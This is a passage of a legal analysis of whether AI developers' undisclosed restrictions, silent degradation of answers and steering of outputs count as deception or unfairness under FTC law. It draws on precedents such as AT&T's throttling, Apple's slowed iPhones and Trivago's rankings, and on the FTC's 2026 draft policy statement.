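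Under Ohlhausen's approach, a chatbot that gave slightly weaker answers to a very small share of requests would probably remain fit for use, so silence about the weakening would not be deceptive on that ground. McSweeny's approach is more favourable to users, because a deliberately weakened answer affects what they pay for. Ohlhausen also warned the agency against relabelling an unfair omission as a deceptive one to avoid the heavier burden of proving unfairness.

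The agency may also need evidence of what people expect. It once dismissed a complaint against a company that sold unmarked craft goods in Alaska, because nobody had shown that buyers assumed Alaska Natives had made them by hand. Sayyed makes a similar point about chatbots. Surveys may show that people rely on the answers without checking them, but those people might still expect the developer to balance accuracy against safety and legality. A more useful survey would ask users whether they expect an AI service to tell them when it deliberately holds back.

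An enforcer therefore has the strongest case when the developer has said something specific that the hidden restriction makes untrue or incomplete. According to Ohlhausen, most of the FTC's failure-to-disclose cases concern half-truths, and the agency could have presented many of them as cases about false implied claims.

### What kind of disclosure is enough

A seller can prevent deception by giving buyers the missing information in a way they are likely to notice and understand. Fine print usually fails because reasonable people do not read it. In a case against the supermarket chain Giant Food, the FTC agreed that "very few if any" readers would bother to look at the small disclaimer. Accurate body text may not correct a false headline either, since many people glance only at the headline.

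The Federal Trade Commission sometimes accepts small print, depending on whether the people who see a claim will also take in the correction. In advertising for Litton microwave ovens, it accepted a fine-print note that added a qualification of limited relevance, but rejected one that contradicted the headline's description of a survey. It also cleared a contest whose headline might have misled people, because nobody could enter without reading the text that corrected it.

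A seller who attracts a customer with a false claim may have broken the law even if the customer learns the truth before paying. A truthful label does not necessarily excuse a dishonest advertisement, and a money-back guarantee is no defence. Salespeople can also make a disclosure ineffective. One car dealership's contract stated that buyers did not need credit life insurance to get a loan, but the FTC found that sales staff had led some buyers to ignore this statement.

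AI companies already publish many warnings about accuracy, and the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) collected examples in its 2026 comments to the FTC. OpenAI warns users in its terms that outputs "may not always be accurate", and Anthropic tells users in its terms to confirm answers independently. ICLE accepts that terms of service cannot always cure a deceptive claim, but doubts that broad marketing about accuracy could outweigh such specific warnings.

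That argument is fairly strong when the complaint is about ordinary mistakes, but much weaker when the developer has caused the fault on purpose. A user who reads that answers may contain errors will assume the errors are accidental. She won't learn from the warning that the company may have chosen to give her a worse answer. The warning might even make things worse by giving her an innocent explanation for a result the developer planned.

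Policy-level notice can prevent deception only if a customer is likely to see it before she buys. Instance-level notice corrects the impression that a particular answer is complete, but it comes too late to undo a false promise that persuaded her to subscribe. Neither notice has to explain how the restriction works.

### When silence is unfair

Silence that is not deceptive may still be unfair. The FTC set out its approach to unfairness in a 1980 letter to two senators, and the test is now in the FTC Act at 15 U.S.C. 45(n). A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC must show all three parts, which makes unfairness harder to prove than deception.

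*Substantial injury* usually means lost money, though risks to health and safety also count. Trivial or speculative harm does not, and emotional harm alone rarely does. But an injury can be substantial if it does a little harm to many people or severe harm to a few, as with the tractors. A hidden restriction could therefore qualify by wasting a little of many subscribers' money or by leaving a few people with dangerously incomplete instructions.

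Consumers can *reasonably avoid* an injury only if they understand the risk. International Harvester argued that farmers could have stayed safe by leaving their fuel caps alone, as the manual told them to. The FTC answered that the farmers did not know why this mattered. One farmer had removed fuel caps "many, many" times to check the fuel level and had never seen any come out. ICLE argues that dissatisfied chatbot users can protect themselves by switching to a competitor, but users have no reason to switch over a weakness they cannot detect.

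A developer's purpose becomes relevant in the *balance of benefits*. In International Harvester, the FTC weighed the burns against the benefits of the company's silence, not the usefulness of its tractors. It found no benefit that came close to offsetting the injuries, and then compared those injuries with the cost of a warning. The agency thought the roughly $2.8 million spent on the 1980 campaign was reasonable, and suggested that a clearly worded line in the manual might have been enough. Under the 1980 letter, the balance also includes the wider burdens of a remedy, including weaker incentives to innovate.

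This suggests that the developer of a hidden AI safeguard must justify the secrecy as well as the restriction. If a filter would prevent just as much harm with a notice to users, keeping it secret adds no benefit. The developer would need to show that disclosure would make the safeguard less effective, or that its burdens would outweigh its benefits.

ICLE also raises a constitutional objection. An unfairness claim over misleading chatbot answers would treat speech itself as the injury, and the First Amendment protects much false speech. The objection is strongest when the complaint is about a chatbot's slant on a political question, and weaker when a company has sold someone working code but deliberately supplied code that fails.

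### An example: the translation app

Suppose a company sells a translation app for $12 a month. The company worries that people might use it to read foreign papers on chemical weapons, so it adds a filter that recognises chemical text and translates it more vaguely. The filter affects 2% of translations, and users see no notice. An importer uses the app to read the handling instructions for an industrial cleaner. The translation reads smoothly but leaves out the temperature above which the cleaner gives off toxic gas.

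First, suppose the company advertises that "every translation is the best our engine can produce". This is clearly deceptive. The express claim about the product's performance is untrue for one translation in fifty, and the FTC would presume that it is material. The company could not defend itself by pointing to the other 98%, since it promised its best every time, or by citing its wish to prevent weapons. A vaguer slogan, such as "the world's finest translator", would probably count as puffery, and the agency would have to look for some other misleading impression.

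The company might ask the FTC not to bring a case. The agency looks closely before bringing one over a cheap product that people buy often and can easily evaluate, because sellers of such products depend on repeat customers. Sayyed thinks this factor favours many AI services, though he concedes that some outputs are harder to evaluate than others. Translations are hard to evaluate, for example, because people who need them usually cannot read the original.

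If the company advertises only the price and the list of languages, the half-truth theory fails, because there is no claim about quality for the hidden filter to make misleading. The FTC could still compare the translation to an abridged book, because the importer receives a text that appears to be complete. The company would answer that an app that works normally 98% of the time is reasonably fit for use. A good consumer survey might settle the question. Without one, either side could win the deception case, and Ohlhausen's reading of the law would favour the company.

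Unfairness would then be the more natural claim. If the app has 500,000 subscribers who each make 50 translations a month, the filter weakens 500,000 of those 25 million translations. Many will be harmless, but some will cost people money or put them at risk, as with the importer. Users cannot avoid this harm because they cannot see it. The main dispute would be whether secrecy helps. The company can claim a real benefit if weapons-makers who saw a notice would simply reword the text until it got through, but very little if a visible refusal would stop them equally well.

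Finally, suppose the company discloses the filter on page 200 of the manual. If it still promises its best work in every advertisement, the disclosure does not cure the deception, because the promise remains prominent and hardly any buyer will read that far. If its advertisements make no such promise, the disclosure slightly strengthens its defence against a charge of deception, but the importer still has no reason to doubt the text in front of him. The disclosure also does not make the injury reasonably avoidable for someone who never sees that page.

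A notice above each affected translation would change the result much more than the disclosure on page 200 does. The importer would know to ask a human translator, and the company could keep the filter's triggers secret. The company would still have to drop the promise that every translation is its best.

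## How were earlier hidden limits and biased rankings punished?

No regulator or court appears to have punished a company for an undisclosed restriction on an AI system. The nearest precedents involve phone companies, device makers and comparison websites that secretly limited a product or let payments influence advice they presented as neutral. Each precedent's relevance to AI depends mostly on what the seller had told its customers.

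### Throttling "unlimited" data

The American phone company AT&T Mobility sold smartphone plans with "unlimited" data from 2007 to 2010 and let existing customers renew them afterwards. In 2011 it began to throttle these customers, cutting their data speeds once they had used a certain amount in a billing period, sometimes as little as two gigabytes. The FTC sued in October 2014, alleging that speeds often fell by 80 to 90%, which made web browsing, GPS navigation and video streaming difficult or nearly impossible. By its count, AT&T had throttled at least 3.5 million customers a total of more than 25 million times.

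People in AT&T's own focus groups had strongly objected to the idea of throttling, and the company received thousands of complaints once throttling began. Evidence like this makes it hard for a seller to argue that customers would not have cared about a limit.

According to eWeek's *FCC, FTC Sue AT&T for Throttling Data Speeds for Millions of Customers*, the lawsuit had two counts, one for an unfair throttling programme and one for deceptively failing to disclose it. The FTC objected that AT&T had changed the terms while customers were still under contract, and that those who cancelled after being slowed down had to pay fees, typically hundreds of dollars. It also objected that AT&T had not properly told customers about the throttling when they renewed. The complaint about changed terms would fit an AI company that sold a year's subscription and weakened the model in the third month. It fits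 a monthly plan less well, because the customer can leave cheaply, although she may not know that the model has been weakened.

AT&T spent years arguing that the FTC had no jurisdiction over it. It lost that argument in the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, in 2018, and settled the following year for $60 million, or about $17 for each of the 3.5 million customers in the complaint. Under the settlement, AT&T may still throttle, but it must prominently disclose any material restriction when it describes the speed or amount of its data or calls a plan "unlimited". The FTC specified that AT&T could not put the disclosure in fine print or behind a hyperlink. A company spokesman told CBS News that a commissioner's harsher allegations had never been proved in court and that the throttling had stopped well before the settlement (*AT&T "baited" customers with unlimited data plans, FTC says*).

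TracFone, the largest American seller of prepaid mobile service, had already paid $40 million in January 2015 over similar conduct. It advertised "unlimited" plans for about $45 a month under brands such as Straight Talk, but generally slowed customers' data after one to three gigabytes and suspended it at four or five. The FTC alleged that the limits had no technical reason, such as network congestion. Internal documents showed that TracFone wanted to "reduce the high costs" of providing the data it had promised.

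Customers close to a limit often received a call about their "excessive data usage", but TracFone didn't tell them what the limit was. From September 2013 it also disclosed the throttling in some places, often in very small print or on the back of the package. The FTC considered neither the calls nor these disclosures adequate. A chatbot that warned a user of "unusual activity" before quietly giving her weaker answers would have much the same problem.

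Jessica Rich, who then ran the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, told a reporter that the agency would not have challenged the throttling if TracFone had clearly disclosed it. "This case is about false advertising," she said, in remarks that RV Mobile Internet reproduced. The same reasoning would cover an AI company that sold "unlimited access to our most capable model" and then secretly weakened the model for heavy users. It applies much less clearly to a company that advertised only "an AI assistant". Most hidden AI restrictions also depend on what a user asks rather than how much she uses the service, so they are harder to notice than a slow connection.

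### Apple's slowed iPhones

Apple's case is closer to an AI safeguard, because the company said it was protecting the phones it slowed down. As an iPhone's battery ages, it becomes less able to supply sudden bursts of current, and the phone may shut down without warning. In January 2017 Apple released iOS 10.2.1, an update that monitored the battery's temperature, charge and impedance (its resistance to the flow of current) and slowed parts of the phone when a shutdown was likely.

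Apple told Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, that the feature had reduced shutdowns by more than 80% on the iPhone 6s and more than 70% on the iPhone 6 among users who had experienced them. But apps could take longer to open, scrolling could become jerky, and the phone might dim its screen, lower its speaker volume or disable the camera flash.

At the time, Apple said only that its updates brought "improvements" and fixed "bugs", according to the appeals judge Nguyen (2022) in *In re Apple Inc. Device Performance Litigation*. In February 2017 it added that the update improved power management to avoid unexpected shutdowns, but did not mention slower phones. It acknowledged the slowdown on 20 December 2017, after independent researchers published their findings. Apple then apologised, offered cheaper batteries and, in March 2018, made the feature optional.

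#### The American settlements

In November 2020 Apple agreed to pay $113 million to settle with California and 33 other states. The two main allegations, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Becerra Announces $113 Million Multistate Settlement Against Apple* (2020), were that Apple had concealed a battery problem and that it had claimed its updates would improve power management when they would also reduce performance. The second allegation fits the half-truth theory, since the benefit was real but Apple left out the loss of performance. The Arizona Attorney General's *Arizona will receive more than $5 million in settlement* adds an allegation about motive, that Apple had profited by selling new iPhones to people whose old ones it had slowed. Apple has always denied that it meant to force upgrades (MacRumors, *Apple Fined 25 Million Euros in France for Slowing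 Down Older iPhones*, 2020), and it admitted no wrongdoing in the settlement (Fortune, 2020).

The states let Apple keep slowing phones as long as it told people. Apple agreed to maintain a prominent web page about how it manages battery performance, which is a form of policy-level notice. It must also clearly notify affected customers when an update materially changes their phone's performance, and show the battery's condition in the settings menu. These two requirements come close to instance-level notice, although the terms California published do not require a message each time the phone slows down.

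Customers also sued Apple. The courts combined 67 federal lawsuits into one, with 122 named plaintiffs and 76 claims. The trial judge dismissed the claims about defective batteries but let the claims about the updates proceed, in particular a theory of "computer intrusion". The plaintiffs alleged that Apple had interfered with phones its customers owned, in breach of computer-fraud statutes and the old rule against meddling with someone else's belongings. This theory would be hard to use against a chatbot developer, because the model normally runs on computers that the developer owns or rents.

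Apple settled in 2020 for between $310 million and $500 million. Claimants had to swear that they had "experienced diminished performance" on their phone. The administrator sent more than 95 million notices and received about 3.3 million claims, so few that the $310 million minimum applied. Each approved claim was worth about $128 before legal fees. A similar condition in an AI case could exclude nearly everyone, since people who receive a silently degraded answer usually don't know it. It would be better to decide whom to pay using the AI company's own records of when its safeguard acted.

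The appeals court set aside the settlement's approval in 2022 because the trial judge had started by presuming the deal was fair. He approved the settlement again after a stricter review, as Bloomberg Law's *Apple $310 Million iPhone Battery Deal Gets Judge's Nod Again* (2023) reports. The last appeal ended in August 2023, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers, Cotchett, Pitre & McCarthy (2023). None of these rulings decided whether Apple had deceived anyone.

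The settlement resolved little, as a later lawsuit shows. In *Margolis v. Apple Inc* (2025), owners of the iPhone 7 claimed that Apple had misled them about how much another update, iOS 15, would slow their phones. The federal trial court for the Northern District of California dismissed their claim under the federal computer-fraud statute, which had helped the earlier plaintiffs reach a settlement. It also dismissed several consumer protection claims but let part of the case continue.

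#### The French settlement

In January 2018 a French consumer association accused Apple of deliberately slowing old phones so that people would replace them sooner. The French consumer protection authority, the DGCCRF, investigated. According to Jones Day's *Apple Settles with French Authorities over €25 Million Fine* (2020), it objected to Apple's failure to tell users that software updates could slow their phones, rather than to the slowdown itself. It treated this failure as a misleading commercial practice by omission, which is a criminal offence in France.

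The authority offered to settle, with the public prosecutor's approval, and in February 2020 Apple agreed to pay €25 million and publish a statement on its website for a month. Jones Day explains that under French law a company can be punished for omitting material information, just as it can for a deliberate falsehood.

The French case against Apple is probably the best precedent for a user who was given a degraded answer without being told, by a company that had promised her nothing specific. The French authority did not need to point to a slogan like "unlimited", and it did not accept Apple's reason for the slowdown as an excuse for failing to disclose it. But because Apple settled, no French court tested the authority's theory.

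#### The Italian fine

The AGCM objected to the effects of Apple's updates as well as to its silence about them. In the autumn of 2018 it fined Apple €10 million, half for its conduct over the updates and half for not properly informing buyers about battery life and care. These were the largest fines the law allowed, according to the AGCM's *Apple and Samsung fined for software updates that have caused serious troubles* (2018). The authority found that an earlier update, iOS 10, had caused many of the shutdowns by demanding more power than worn batteries could supply. Apple then released the slowdown feature to contain the problem, without telling users what it was doing.

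Apple argued that it had acted diligently, since the feature had greatly reduced the shutdowns. It also argued that the risk of a slowdown was too small to require a warning, that iPhone owners would have installed the update anyway, and that it earned nothing from free software. The AGCM rejected all of these arguments. It reasoned that Apple had to assess the risk and tell owners about it, because Apple designed both the phone and its software and owners could only trust the company. The AGCM also faulted Apple for reducing the speed and computing power that it had advertised and that people had paid for.

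The authority was equally critical of how Apple made the decision. Apple had concluded that customers were better off with a slower phone than one that might shut down, and it imposed that compromise without asking them. It used repeated reminders to press people to install the updates and gave them no way to return to the earlier software. The AGCM therefore found the conduct aggressive as well as misleading.

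Apple appealed, but the regional administrative court of Lazio upheld the decision in full in May 2020. Cappai (2020) explains in *Il caso Apple e Samsung* that Apple's update message had invited users to visit a web page for more information. The court held that this did not make up for the omission, because a seller's message has to be complete when it first reaches the consumer. An AI developer that announced a model on one page and described its hidden limits in a long technical document on another would face the same objection.

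#### Protecting customers and protecting the public

None of these authorities accepted a protective purpose as an excuse for saying nothing. Two differences could help an AI developer, though. Apple was protecting the same people whose phones it slowed, so it could have let them choose between a slower phone and the risk of a shutdown. A developer that limits help with nerve agents is protecting the public from some of its users, and it cannot sensibly let those users switch the limit off. The Italian objection to misleading customers therefore applies better to such a developer than the objection to deciding on their behalf, which applies poorly.

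Apple's case also differs because telling iPhone owners about the feature would not have made it less effective. The case therefore does not show how a regulator would answer Anthropic's argument that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses.

### Samsung's update and HP's ink cartridges

The AGCM announced a €5 million fine for Samsung on the same day as Apple's. From May 2016, Samsung had repeatedly urged Galaxy Note 4 owners to install a version of Android meant for a newer phone. It did not warn them that the update could cause serious malfunctions, and it charged high prices for out-of-warranty repairs.

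The Samsung case was about an undisclosed side effect, and nobody had to show that the company slowed the phones on purpose. An AI company could face a similar complaint if it pushed customers onto a new model that it knew was worse at something they relied on. Cappai notes that much of the update came from Google, which develops Android. The authority still held Samsung responsible, apparently because the company could have tested the software on its phones before releasing it. The same reasoning might apply to a business that sells a chatbot built on another company's model, at least for restrictions that it knew about or could have found by testing.

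HP's printers offer a closer parallel to an undisclosed refusal policy. In September 2016 many owners found that their printers had stopped accepting cheaper ink cartridges from other makers. HP had installed software that checked each cartridge's chip and rejected certain non-HP chips. Owners could see that their cartridges had been rejected, but they did not know about the rule behind the rejection, and some printers displayed a false message that the cartridge was damaged.

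HP said it wanted to protect its technology and its customers' printing. It apologised for communicating badly and released optional software that removed the block on the affected models. It later paid $1.5 million to settle a US class action. In December 2020 the AGCM fined HP €10 million, partly because it had not clearly told buyers that their printers would reject many other makers' cartridges.

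The Italian objection would apply to the tenant whose chatbot would not write to her landlord, but the analogy is limited. People have long expected to buy ink from any maker, and HP's rule made the printer more expensive to use. It is less clear that anyone expects a chatbot to accept every request. An AI company would be in a much worse position if it gave a false reason for refusing, for example by telling the tenant that its servers were busy.

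### Rankings and advice presented as neutral

A ranking can mislead even when every item in it is accurate, because people also rely on the order. In 2002, FTC staff applied this idea to search engines after a consumer group complained that several of them mixed paid results with ordinary ones. The staff wrote to the companies, advising them to disclose clearly when a website had paid for its position, but did not recommend a lawsuit.

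The staff wrote again in June 2013, after finding that search engines had made their advertisements harder to distinguish from other results. They explained that consumers ordinarily expect a search engine to rank results by relevance, not by payment, so failing to distinguish paid results could be deceptive. They also advised that voice assistants, which have no screen to show a label, should announce paid results aloud. A chatbot that recommends a single savings account is in a similar position, since it offers no list in which a user could spot the advertisement.

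These letters are staff advice and do not bind a court. Because they concern payment, they would support a complaint against a chatbot that secretly favoured a paying bank, but would be of limited help against one that favoured a political view, unless the developer had promised neutrality.

LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products, told readers that its information was objective and unbiased and that advertisers' payments did not affect it. The FTC alleged in February 2020 that LendEDU sold positions in its rankings to lenders, and that its employees and their friends and relatives had written most of the favourable reviews of LendEDU on another site. LendEDU settled for $350,000. The case applies almost directly to an AI adviser that claims to be independent while taking money for recommendations.

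Trivago, which compares hotel prices, fought its case in court. In Australian television advertisements, it told viewers that it would help them find the cheapest rate for a hotel room. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued, and computer scientists gave expert evidence on how the ranking algorithm worked. The algorithm gave heavy weight to how much each booking site would pay Trivago for a click. In about two-thirds of listings, the top offer was not the cheapest. Trivago also displayed crossed-out prices that could be for a luxury room when the offer was for a standard one, which made savings look larger than they were.

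The Federal Court of Australia ruled against Trivago in January 2020, and the company lost its appeal that November. In April 2022 the court ordered it to pay A$44.7 million. This is the strongest decision on hidden steering because judges ruled on a contested case after examining the evidence, including how the algorithm worked. Trivago was liable even though price was one of the several factors the algorithm combined.

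An AI model is harder to examine in this way because its developer may not be able to point to a number for the weight the model gives a sponsor. A system prompt with an instruction to favour one bank would be much easier to use as evidence, as would records of which recommendations earned the developer money.

### The FTC's cases about AI ability

The FTC has brought several cases against companies that overstated what their AI could do. DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" but had not tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. It agreed to pay $193,000 in 2024. Evolv sold AI-powered security scanners to schools and, according to the FTC, made false claims about how well they could detect weapons while ignoring harmless items. Its November 2024 settlement let some schools cancel their contracts. In December 2024, the FTC accused IntelliVision of claiming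 without adequate evidence that its facial recognition software was free of racial and gender bias. The FTC also challenged Workado's claims about the training and accuracy of its detector of AI-written text. Workado advertised the detector as 98% accurate, but it was 53% accurate in tests on general writing.

In these cases the product fell short because it was not good enough, and nobody alleged that the company had secretly held it back. The same theory could still apply to a hidden restriction. If a developer advertised its unrestricted model's test scores but sold customers a version it had deliberately weakened on the same kind of task, it would be overstating the ability of the product it sold. The FTC would not need a special rule about restrictions to bring that case.

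In June 2025, Italy's AGCM began investigating the Chinese developer DeepSeek for not warning users clearly enough that its chatbot could produce false information. It closed the case after DeepSeek promised better warnings. This case too was about errors that DeepSeek had not intended.

### Broken promises, settlements and silence

| Case | What the seller said or left out | Outcome | Did a court rule on whether the conduct was unlawful? |
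|---|---|---|---|
| TracFone, US | Promised "unlimited" data | $40 million settlement, 2015 | No |
| AT&T, US | Promised "unlimited" data | $60 million settlement, 2019 | No; an appeals court ruled only on jurisdiction |
| Apple, US states | Said updates improved power management, left out the slowdown | $113 million settlement, 2020 | No |
| Apple, US class action | Said updates brought "improvements", left out the slowdown | Settlement of at least $310 million, 2020 | No; courts ruled on which claims could proceed and on the settlement |
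| Apple, France | Left out the slowdown | €25 million criminal settlement, 2020 | No |
| Apple, Italy | Promoted the updates, left out their risks and details about batteries | €10 million fine, 2018 | Yes, for the authority in 2020 |
| Samsung, Italy | Urged owners to update, left out the risk of malfunctions | €5 million fine, 2018 | Samsung's appeal was pending in June 2020 |
| HP, US class action | Left out the block on other makers' cartridges | $1.5 million settlement | No |
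| LendEDU, US | Promised unbiased information | $350,000 settlement, 2020 | No |
| Trivago, Australia | Promised to help find the cheapest rate | A$44.7 million penalty, 2022 | Yes, for the regulator |

In most of these cases, the seller had said something that its hidden conduct contradicted. The contradiction was hard to dispute when the claim was as clear as "unlimited" or "unbiased". Even Italy's AGCM, which put much weight on what Apple had left out, also relied on the performance Apple had advertised.

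The American cases are also limited as precedents, despite the sums involved, because no court in this group decided after a trial that a hidden limit was deceptive. A company may settle to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial, and a settlement binds only its parties. The settlements do show which legal theories the FTC and the states were willing to pursue, and that they generally asked for clear disclosure and let the company keep its limit.

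The French settlement with Apple comes closest to punishing silence alone. In the United States, the Northern District of California has let a case based partly on silence go forward, in which iPhone XR buyers complained that Apple never disclosed that the phone's antennas differed from those in two more expensive models. The court found that Apple's partial statements could have obliged it to say more, and it also allowed separate "pure omissions" claims that did not depend on those statements. At that stage the judge had to assume that the buyers' account was true. Under this ruling, an AI user in California could sue even if the developer had broken no promise, but she would still have to prove that the developer had a duty to tell her about the restriction.

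## What does the FTC's 2026 proposal say about steering AI outputs?

The cases against AT&T, Apple and LendEDU rested largely on what the companies had told their customers. AI companies have rarely said anything so specific about their restrictions, but the FTC argued in a July 2026 proposal that ordinary AI marketing already implies a promise that the system tries to give the best answer it can. Under the proposal, a company may violate Section 5 if it secretly designs the system to do something else.

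On 1 July 2026, the FTC voted two to none to release a nine-page draft of its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The draft appeared in the Federal Register on 7 July, and the public had until 31 July to comment. In a policy statement, an agency explains how it intends to apply a law it already enforces. The FTC's statement would give companies no new duties, and the agency would still have to prove deception in each case. The FTC does not appear to have issued a final version by early December 2026.

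### From "tech censorship" to Executive Order 14365

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, had been moving towards this theory since early 2025. That February the agency asked the public for accounts of "tech censorship", meaning online platforms restricting users because of their views. In August Ferguson wrote to Alphabet, Google's parent company, about reports that Gmail's spam filter treated Republican fundraising emails more harshly than Democratic ones. He also warned more than a dozen technology companies that they might deceive Americans if they censored them or weakened their data security to satisfy foreign governments. In February 2026 he wrote to Apple about claims that Apple News favoured left-leaning publications. In these letters, Ferguson relied on the idea that a company can violate Section 5 by handling content in a way its customers would not expect.

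In Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025, President Trump told the FTC to explain when the federal ban on deception overrides state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs of AI models". The order allowed 90 days for this, as ICLE notes, and the FTC took more than six months. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) quoted Ferguson as wanting to hear about "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends".

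The order was about state law, but the FTC had to decide when an altered answer deceives a customer before it could respond. That part of the draft matters most for hidden restrictions. It also departs from the agency's earlier AI cases. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) points out that those cases were largely about false claims about what AI products could do.

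### The FTC's argument step by step

The FTC starts with advertising. *Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026) quotes the agency's central finding that AI companies have told consumers their systems "aim to produce the best output possible given technological and resource constraints". As evidence, the FTC cites the companies' own marketing, in which Anthropic calls Claude "safe, accurate, and secure", xAI calls its chatbot Grok a "truth-seeking AI companion", and OpenAI says it is working hard to make its systems more useful and reliable.

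People use chatbots for schoolwork, health, money and relationships, and according to the FTC's draft they accept the answers without further checking more than 90% of the time. The FTC concludes that consumers expect truthful and accurate answers and have no reason to suspect a hidden ideological aim. However, IAPP's *Consumers deserve the truth about AI systems* quotes a passage in which the agency accepts that a user may want something other than accuracy, such as entertainment. The FTC also accepts that AI systems usually pursue several objectives at once, and that this will often match what consumers expect.

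From these two points the FTC concludes that a company is likely to deceive its customers if, without adequate disclaimers, it steers its system "toward unexpected objectives" and away from those its users set or would reasonably expect (quoted in Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*). The agency's main example is a developer that secretly trains a model to distort factual answers to correct what the developer sees as "historical injustices". The FTC would treat the deception the same way whether the company wanted to comply with a state law, avoid politically inflammatory answers, promote its employees' politics or make money.

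Most of the draft's examples are ideological, and Reuters led with them. *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, 2026) reported that companies could get into trouble for training chatbots to avoid responses that discriminate against particular groups. But the draft's reasoning is broader than its examples. The law firm ZwillGen quotes it as describing the problem as intentionally producing "a worse output in service of another objective", which is close to a definition of silent degradation for any objective.

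Silent routing also fits the theory, at least where the developer sends a request to a weaker model for its own reasons. A visible refusal under an unpublished policy fits less well, because the user is unlikely to mistake it for the system's best attempt. The tenant, for example, knew that the chatbot had refused to write to her landlord.

#### What the draft leaves out

The exclusion for hallucinations is in footnote 46. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that it may not protect a company that misstates how often hallucinations happen. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that the FTC could punish a company that "merely makes a mistake", and the exclusion answers part of that complaint.

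Footnote 40 exempts refusals to produce content that the First Amendment does not protect, as well as limits that companies impose for cybersecurity. The FTC takes no position in footnote 45 on whether hidden steering might also be unfair. This matters for users who have seen no relevant advertising, because an unfairness case does not depend on what the seller promised.

#### What a company would have to disclose

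The FTC would let a company keep almost any design if the company "clearly and conspicuously" told users that its system puts certain objectives ahead of what they ask for or expect. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) explains that a disclaimer deep in the terms of service would not be enough, and that a single notice that later disappears into fine print probably would not be either. The further the system departs from normal expectations, the more prominent the notice has to be. The agency says disclaimers must be "similarly persistent and prominent" to the impression they correct.

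The FTC's standard is a demanding form of policy-level notice. The developer that mentioned its limit on drone navigation only in a long safety document would not meet it. But the developer would need to disclose only the objective, which it can do without revealing details of the mechanism. A label on each restricted answer would be a particularly persistent notice. A permanent line beside the box where the user types might also meet the standard.

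### Colorado's law and preemption

The FTC's answer to the executive order concerns Colorado. The state's original AI Act required measures against "algorithmic discrimination". Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* points out that the Act did not expressly require companies to build ideological bias into their models. xAI challenged the law in federal court on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case against Colorado. On 27 April the court ordered the state's attorney general not to enforce the law until the state had finished its rulemaking and the court had ruled on the challenge. The legislature then replaced the law with Senate Bill 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 and carries penalties of up to $20,000 for each violation, according to PPC Land. The FTC says the new version "poses many of the same concerns".

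Those concerns are that a developer who can be liable because its system's results differ between groups may distort accurate results to even them out, and may keep quiet about this to avoid admitting the loss of accuracy. The FTC would not accept compliance with state law as an excuse. It also argues that a state law is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory ...". Preemption is the rule that valid federal law overrides state law where the two conflict.

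Critics object mainly to the preemption claim. Sayyed would replace it with a plain statement that obeying a state law is no defence to deception, and ICLE thinks a properly explained version of that point could be useful. Both deny that Colorado's law and Section 5 conflict. For example, a company that sells software for scoring job applicants might adjust the scores to reduce its risk of liability in Colorado. It can comply with both laws by making the adjustment and telling employers about it.

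ICLE contrasts this with *PLIVA, Inc. v. Mensing*, in which state law required generic drug makers to change their labels but federal rules prevented them from doing so on their own, so they could not obey both. ICLE knows of no state AI law that conflicts with Section 5 in this way. The FTC predicts that companies will be tempted to break federal law by hiding their adjustments, but that is different from a state requiring them to do so.

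The agency's main precedent, *Schneidewind v. ANR Pipeline Co.*, is also a poor fit. The Supreme Court held there that the Natural Gas Act preempted a Michigan law because Congress had set up a comprehensive federal scheme. In consumer protection, by contrast, states have long enforced their own laws alongside Section 5. A court would also give the FTC's opinion limited weight. Sayyed cites *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) for the rule that an agency's views on preemption carry little authority without formal rulemaking, and *Loper Bright* (2024) for the rule that judges interpret statutes themselves. To create a binding national duty, the FTC would have to use a slower procedure with advance notice, informal hearings and judicial review.

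The FTC is right that compliance with a state law should not excuse a hidden restriction, but it has not shown that Section 5 displaces Colorado's law. The FTC's own disclosure rule is the best evidence against displacement, because a company that can avoid deception with a notice can generally follow both laws. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, fears that the FTC could pursue a company for trying to comply with a state's rules on discrimination. Even if the FTC were right about Colorado, its theory would not displace the state laws against deceptive practices that an AI user might rely on.

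### Does AI marketing really imply this promise?

The most common legal objection is that the FTC assumes companies made a promise when it needs to prove that they did. Sayyed complains that the agency combined different companies' slogans, many of them puffery, into one "industry-wide" claim. He wants it to examine each company's statements separately, with evidence of how consumers understand them. In *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), published on the technology site Techdirt, Fentonmiller similarly notes that the FTC does not identify a single false advertisement or deceived consumer.

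Szóka and colleagues compare the slogans with statements YouTube made about its commitment to free speech. The conservative group PragerU sued Google, YouTube's owner, for false advertising, in part because YouTube had restricted its videos. In 2020 the Ninth Circuit dismissed the claim, treating statements such as "everyone deserves to have a voice" as opinion or puffery. Encyclopaedia publishers once made grander promises than AI companies do. The *Encyclopedia Americana*, for example, promised readers accuracy and fairness without prejudice "of any kind".

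These are good reasons to doubt that one rule could cover the whole industry, but they are less persuasive as objections to every individual case. The FTC does not have to prove a deception case in a policy statement, and it could survey a particular company's customers before suing. A claim about a company's aim can also be easier to check than it looks. Anthropic knows whether it has instructed Claude to do worse than it could, even though nobody can measure whether Claude is "brilliant". If a good survey found that customers took a company's marketing to mean "we always try to give you our best answer", an instruction to hold back would make that implied claim false.

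In some cases, the FTC could argue deception without relying on a company's marketing. The agency's older reasoning about abridged books, which look complete but are not, would also apply to a deliberately incomplete AI answer, however the company advertises its product. The July draft might have been more persuasive if the agency had relied more on misleading silence and less on taglines.

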